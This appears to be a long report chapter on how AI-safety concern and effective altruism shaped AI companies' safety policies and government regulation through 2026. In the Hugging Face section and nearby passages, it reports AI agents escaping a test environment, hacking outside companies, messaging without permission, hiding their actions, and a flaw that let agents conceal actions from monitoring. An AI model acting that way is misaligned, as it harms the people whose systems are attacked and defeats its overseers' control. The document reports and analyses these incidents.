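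*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a first-person account by an academic AI researcher, gives a historical reason for the difference. Academics remember the "AI winters", when the field lost its good reputation after promising too much, and they learned to avoid talking about the distant future. They are still a bit more cautious. But it has become very hard to find a task they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some say AI will surely surpass people at everything before long, yet they carry on living as before.

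The large surveys all predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face (Smartmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*). The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half would slow or stop it.

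Yet 48.5% of the October respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and most thought the main dangers would come from how people use it. The sample is too small, and the questions too different from those of 2024, to tell whether the summer's events changed many researchers' minds.

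## Have AI companies taken up the concern, and does it bind them?

A company that acts on the worry that AI might end in disaster may have to delay a product or let a rival get ahead, while a researcher who reports the same worry in a survey gives up nothing. Some companies acted on it in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for part of September, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. But both companies set their own terms, and AI companies have often abandoned earlier promises once keeping them became expensive.

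### The safety teams

DeepMind's founders were concerned about AI safety before effective altruism had much money to spend on it. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in London in 2010, told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Thiel and Tallinn, who had funded the Singularity Institute, were early investors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee their technology. Google never said who sat on the board, and DeepMind later tried and failed to win more independence from Google.

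Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they didn't trust Google to develop powerful AI alone. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, which presents itself as that kind of project, but the two companies have competed ever since.

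*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, credits effective altruists with helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, because Musk and Altman took their worries from Bostrom's book and had little to do with the movement. The editorial adds that effective altruists have probably sped up AI by creating more laboratories and so more competition.

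In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes Anthropic's founding strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals feel pressure to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

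OpenAI had a stronger safeguard on paper, a non-profit board that could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, but there is little evidence for what many commentators concluded, that the movement had tried to stop a company that was going too fast. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, but mainly because it bore on Altman's honesty.

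More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Belfield had expected scarce AI staff to use their bargaining power to make companies behave more responsibly, but OpenAI's staff used it to defeat the only people with the legal power to restrain the company.

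In July 2023, OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

### The ethics teams

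Companies also hired people to study bias, privacy and the misuse of products already on sale. DeepMind opened an ethics and society unit in October 2017. In June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Two months later Google's staff learned that the company was planning a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a protest letter complained in an email, quoted by Belfield, that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

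The best-known conflict began in 2020 over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which the March 2023 open letter later cited. Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, co-wrote the paper while leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's staff. She objected, and that December she left. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

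Other companies cut their ethics teams as competition over chatbots grew. Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, although it kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to product work. Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025.

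Companies supported both safety and ethics teams while the work was cheap or good for their reputations, but put products first when either team got in the way. Gebru's treatment also suggests that the companies' later interest in extinction risk didn't simply grow out of an existing commitment to ethics. Some companies cut their ethics teams in the same year that OpenAI announced superalignment.

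### How a frontier safety policy works

Safety researchers got companies to write down in advance when they would hold back a model, something the ethics teams mostly had not achieved. In a frontier safety policy, a company sets a capability threshold, which is a dangerous capability such as being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. The company then tests how close each new model comes to the threshold. If a model reaches it, or if the company can't rule out that it has, the company must put specified safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further.

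Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested the model and could not rule out that it would give a novice substantial help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore added filters that block dangerous answers on those subjects and tightened protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

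A reasonable argument for these changes is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the danger may remain much the same, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the promise now lapses when it would do the most good. The policies also let each company choose its own threshold, run the test and judge the safeguards.

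### Do the founders' beliefs matter?

Companies whose founders had no links to effective altruism also adopted the policies, though later, which suggests that the concern does not depend on the movement.

| Developer | Founders' links to EA or the rationalists | First policy on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Close | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Some | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Some | May 2024 |
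| DeepSeek | None known | December 2024 (joint industry commitments) |
| Meta | None known | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | None known | February 2025 |
| xAI | Some, through Musk | February 2025 (draft) |

The order in which the companies published fits their founders' links fairly well. But the later companies had another reason to publish. Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among 16 companies that had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed looser commitments through an industry association.

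Founders' links to AI safety do not reliably predict what their companies do. Musk had promoted Bostrom's book and paid for early safety research, yet his company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release, and xAI published a report the following month. That spring, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before it published any details of its safety tests.

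In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the AI industry as a whole did not need to slow down. As evidence he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He accepted a setback for Meta without accepting the argument that every company should slow down. A company can evidently hold back a model even if none of its founders came from effective altruism.

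### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software and gained enough privileges to reach a computer with internet access. They then concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers, and broke into it.

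KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies that summer, exchanged messages without permission and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic had less severe incidents.

The break-in resembled the danger that Christiano's evaluators had begun testing for in 2022, because the models had escaped their makers' control in pursuit of a goal. It can also be read as a security failure at a company that had told its models to hack things and then not contained them properly. The technology writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls this second possibility "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He thinks whether people now take safety seriously doesn't depend on which reading is right.

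OpenAI gave up training time in response, but only for a fairly short period. In August it announced a two-week pause in training models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it strengthened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

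At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision may have lost OpenAI a good deal of money, so it passes the test of acting at a cost. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI shares effective altruism's fear. Any company would hesitate to sell software that might break into other people's computers, if only because its customers could sue.

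### The staff letter and a resignation

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories warned that once AI could do AI research, progress might outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The signatories listed on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that staff of Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed too. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped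 to organise the letter, and some critics see effective altruists behind it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who supports much stronger measures, praises the letter's drafting. He points out that the signatories asked for a way to slow down in future without having to agree that anyone should slow down now or that AI might kill everyone. As with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, this modest request brought in more people but makes it harder to know what each of them believes. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" beside his signature. Danny Sawyer of Google, The Decoder reports, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

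The signatories risked less than the Google employees who asked their own employer to give up a contract in 2018. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The letter is still good evidence that the worry has spread inside the industry, because so many people who build these systems, some at companies with no roots in effective altruism, said publicly that AI development might need to slow down.

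Jacob Coxon gave up more in protest, losing his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said neither company was acting responsibly. He left after four months at Anthropic, and under its rules he would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The company's stock market listing was also about two months away.

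Coxon wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and his own conduct suggests that he, at least, was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that a company under pressure to race will "have to cut corners", but he did not accuse Anthropic of having already sacrificed safety to beat its competitors. Marketing also seems an unlikely motive for the reply to Coxon's resignation from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

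### How much is Anthropic willing to slow down?

Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

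Anthropic's CEO proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would later seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported the proposal, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

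On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

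Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he can hardly describe how little 14 days is. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

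A rough calculation supports him. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Under Anthropic's present rule, a 14-day wait after each generation would add up to 84 days, far short of Amodei's range. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which might be enough. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could use older models to keep improving new ones during each wait.

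This fits a company that believes in the danger and also fears losing, but it equally fits one that wants to look responsible without giving up much.

### Are the warnings good for business?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 read partly as a "positioning statement". He published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between such warnings and the enormous sums the same companies are raising.

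The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the case in most detail. No outsider saw the original training date, so nobody can check that Anthropic moved it. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, but after the listing Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The post objects that Anthropic delayed only a training run nobody can see and the general release of some newer models, held back until it has better filters against misuse. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay, although the post acknowledges that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

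Even Amodei's account of Anthropic's security work made Claude look impressive. He wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

But the prospectus supports Anthropic's case more than the blog suggests. A false statement in it would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, as the blog concedes. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue, which could have discouraged them from buying shares. The worry also predates Anthropic by at least five years, since Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016.

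A second suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that will keep them in the lead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants to shape regulation to suit itself. His proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden a small start-up. But limiting everyone's pace would also make it harder for competitors to overtake the leaders. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be the only kind of slowdown the leading companies would accept, but it also suits them best.

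Anthropic can benefit from caution and still be sincere, because the "race to the top" was meant to reward caution. Its actions when caution was likely to cost it money are more informative. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, but that same month it began holding back its Mythos model, and it did so until June. Amodei later wrote on X, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic seems willing to accept real losses for safety, but only when it can decide for itself when to stop accepting them.

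### Can outsiders hold the companies to their word?

Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to solve part of this problem. They would check whether a company was following its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. OpenAI had already let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. In October the two groups reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

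The companies still decide how much outsiders can see. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access an employee has, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. He is also not persuaded by Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

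Employees who talk to the evaluators may also be taking a risk. In early October, less than a month after Altman promised to let evaluators in, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that it still supported outside evaluation and that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. KJZZ reports that they dispute this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even with full access, the evaluators in Amodei's plan could only report that a company had broken its promises, and would have no power to stop a training run.

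## What have governments adopted, and through whom?

Unlike the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, governments can fine an AI company or order it to stop, but they have seldom done so. Most of what they adopted before 2023 came from AI ethics and dealt with discrimination, privacy and accountability. Since then they have added measures against dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Frazier wrote in 2024 that officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and, to a lesser extent, Japan had expressed concerns that originated with the AI safety community. He was largely right about their origin, but effective altruists rarely got a measure adopted on their own, and politicians often kept a measure while changing the reason for it.

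### The rules on fairness

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a version of them the following month. Under these non-binding principles, AI should respect human rights, people should be able to understand it well enough to challenge it, and somebody should be accountable for it. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

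The European Commission convened an expert group of 52 academics, company representatives and campaigners, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Although Tallinn, the early funder of AI safety, was a member, the group gave long-term dangers only a short passage in the guidelines and noted in a footnote that many people thought ideas such as superintelligence unrealistic.

In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing, it requires companies to keep records, check their data for bias and let a person oversee the system. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for most other uses.

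American cities and states passed narrower laws. New York City was the first place in the country to require bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to Smith's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026). Colorado followed in 2024 with a law on systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or a place in education. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) advises businesses to track such laws separately from the newer ones on frontier models, because the two groups cover different companies and harms.

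Effective altruists had little to do with any of these measures. People in the tradition of Weizenbaum and Gebru might have produced the same policies even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

### The British institute

In March 2023 the British government's white paper on AI mentioned existential risk only in passing and described it as unlikely. By November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had hosted a world summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an institute to test advanced models.

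Public excitement about ChatGPT peaked in April 2023, and the extinction statement came out in May. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were in "a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

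Two advisers did much of the work of creating the institute. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that became the institute, according to Time. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been a doctoral student of Krueger's, spent two years as a civil servant creating the institute and the summit. Clifford says in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) that few people deserve more credit than Rajkumar for the state's new expertise in AI.

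Both men had some contact with effective altruism. Krueger called himself "EA-adjacent" and had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Clifford spoke at an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023, where he urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or arrange a secondment. When asked about this, the government said he was not part of the core movement. The taskforce's partners had stronger ties to the movement, since effective altruist donors funded three of the four organisations it announced that September.

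Other people also wanted the institute. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, and he worried most about engineered viruses and cyberattacks. National security figures advised the taskforce. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College, along with two technology lobby groups, among those who welcomed the launch. But the institute imposed no duties on them, so welcoming it took about as little commitment as signing a statement.

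Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist, said at the time that groups like his had been lobbying ministers for years. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. This fits Haas's theory very well. A surprise left ministers looking for experts, and effective altruists had spent a decade training some. They supplied many of the people and much of the agenda, but they had also been available in 2019, when no prime minister sought their help.

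*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the institute's job is to test new kinds of AI so that people understand what each model can do. The institute imposes no requirements, so companies choose whether to let it test their models, and it cannot stop a release.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, so a government could sign it with either AI safety or AI ethics in mind. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reports that Bengio agreed to lead a first scientific report. That work grew into the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members to its advisory panel.

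The report covers unreliable systems, discrimination, lost jobs and invasions of privacy alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It therefore reflects the views of the world's specialists more fairly than the extinction statement does, but is less useful as evidence of a consensus on extinction.

Governments soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI summits. The 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit and the 2026 one in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, and much of the discussion at both concerned investment and access to the technology. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. Both cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, and neither can bind member states.

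### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft attached duties to particular uses of AI, so it barely covered models without a fixed use. The Future of Life Institute noticed this early and lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose models. The institute has clear ties to effective altruism, since Tallinn co-founded it and Open Philanthropy helped fund its first grants.

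AI ethics researchers asked the EU for much the same change. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, published an argument against exempting general-purpose models. Gebru and more than 50 other experts and organisations signed it. They feared that developers would build harmful flaws into their models and leave the smaller firms that used them to deal with the consequences. The two groups had quarrelled in public over the pause letter a few weeks earlier.

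The European Parliament adopted rules for such models in its version of the law that June. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. The compromise the following month put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

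Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

An explanatory passage in the Act combines concerns from the two traditions. Its list of possible systemic risks includes harmful bias and discrimination, as well as models "making copies of themselves". Few legislators would have thought of self-copying on their own, but Christiano's evaluators had already tested whether GPT-4 could do it.

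The ties to effective altruism are easier to see in the code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Bengio chaired one working group, and Rajkumar, who had left the British civil service by then, was a vice-chair. Another group had as a vice-chair Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford and has long relied on effective altruist funding. But that group's chair, Marietje Schaake, was a former member of the European Parliament better known for opposing the power of technology companies.

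Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider threats to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that these aren't systemic. The code therefore gives more weight to AI safety than the Act does, which gives the two traditions roughly equal space. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

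### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to pass a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It is the first to require annual independent audits.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the law, SB 315. Didech's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits of frontier developers with rules for chatbots that children use. Effective altruist writing rarely pairs these two subjects, though it is natural for a state legislator to do so.

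A non-profit called Secure AI helped shape the bill. Its founder, Nick Beckstead, has close ties to effective altruism. According to *About Me*, he was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, ran the FTX Future Fund, and then led policy work at the Center for AI Safety.

But Secure AI was one of several groups that asked for amendments. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) lists the others as Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. OpenAI also testified in favour of the bill. It wanted the big states to pass matching laws that would serve as a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

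The Republican leader in the Senate, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The sponsors then amended the bill to specify who could be an auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor two weeks after his complaint. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5.

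The vote is good evidence that support for AI regulation has spread beyond effective altruism, because few of those 162 legislators can have had any connection with the movement. It is weaker evidence that they share the movement's concern. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Didech argues that the harms are not theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility. He could defend the whole law by citing harms like these, without mentioning extinction.

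The law's text is closer to the movement's concern than his speech was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year.

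From January 2028 these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and pay an outsider to audit them every year. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though for a company with OpenAI's revenue the publicity matters more than the fine.

Several technology trade groups opposed the audits, saying there was not yet an agreed way to do them. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, said the bill would force small firms to spend money on lawyers instead of innovation. The revenue threshold currently exempts nearly all of them, although he is right that it may cover more companies as the industry grows.

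The law's supporters made a better criticism, which is that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that some companies' current plans are too vague to audit, for example when a company says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. Illinois has therefore made companies' frontier safety policies enforceable but lets the companies write them.

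### What survived a change of president

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 tested whether any of these measures depended on friendly politicians. His administration opposes most AI regulation, and some of its officials have attacked effective altruism by name.

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required companies to tell the government about safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and had directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. California, New York and Illinois have since used the same threshold in their laws, and Illinois also uses the same phrase for the calculations.

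The American AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had become head of AI safety in 2024, also survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It continued to test companies' models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, supported more testing and called for research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, both popular subjects in AI safety research.

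Work on fairness did much worse. The plan directed the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. A separate order barred federal agencies from buying what it called "woke" AI.

In March 2026 the White House published a national framework of recommendations for Congress, with seven priorities: protecting children, protecting communities where companies build data centres, copyright, free speech, innovation, training workers, and overriding state laws on AI. Smith, a critic who studies bias, points out that it leaves out discrimination, transparency, environmental damage and the privacy of adults, which is easy to verify. She adds that it would override the laws in New York City and Colorado. Catastrophic risk is also missing from the seven priorities,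 so the framework was not a clear victory for AI safety.

Britain made a similar change under a Labour government. When it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Fortune (2025) disputes this, noting that Sunak had also asked the institute to look at manipulation of public opinion and at biased systems in transport and emergency services. The institute still studies whether models behave as intended, copy themselves or evade human control. Ministers therefore dropped the work that came from AI ethics but kept the work that came from AI safety, even though they removed "safety" from the name.

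AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that fears about existential risk often crowded out attention to the harms companies were already doing, and that politicians' support for any limits disappeared soon afterwards. This may be partly true of Britain, where one small institute had to choose its subjects. It explains less about the United States, where the administration cut work on fairness because it objected to that work. Smith quotes David Sacks, then the administration's chief adviser on AI, calling state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". It also explains less about the EU, which passed its rules on discrimination and its rules on frontier models in the same law.

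Testing more likely survived because officials could justify it as national security. Even a government that dislikes both effective altruism and AI ethics wants to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The concern became more durable once it no longer depended on agreement with Bostrom, but the version that lasted is narrower than his.

### The White House accord

The administration moved a little closer to the safety field in 2026, as models got better at hacking. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, he signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

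Each of the six companies promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will make sure that the company fixes any problems. Only Anthropic among the six has close ties to effective altruism.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can formally enforce it, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms. The accord doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. They accepted that the same steps might one day become law, Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports.

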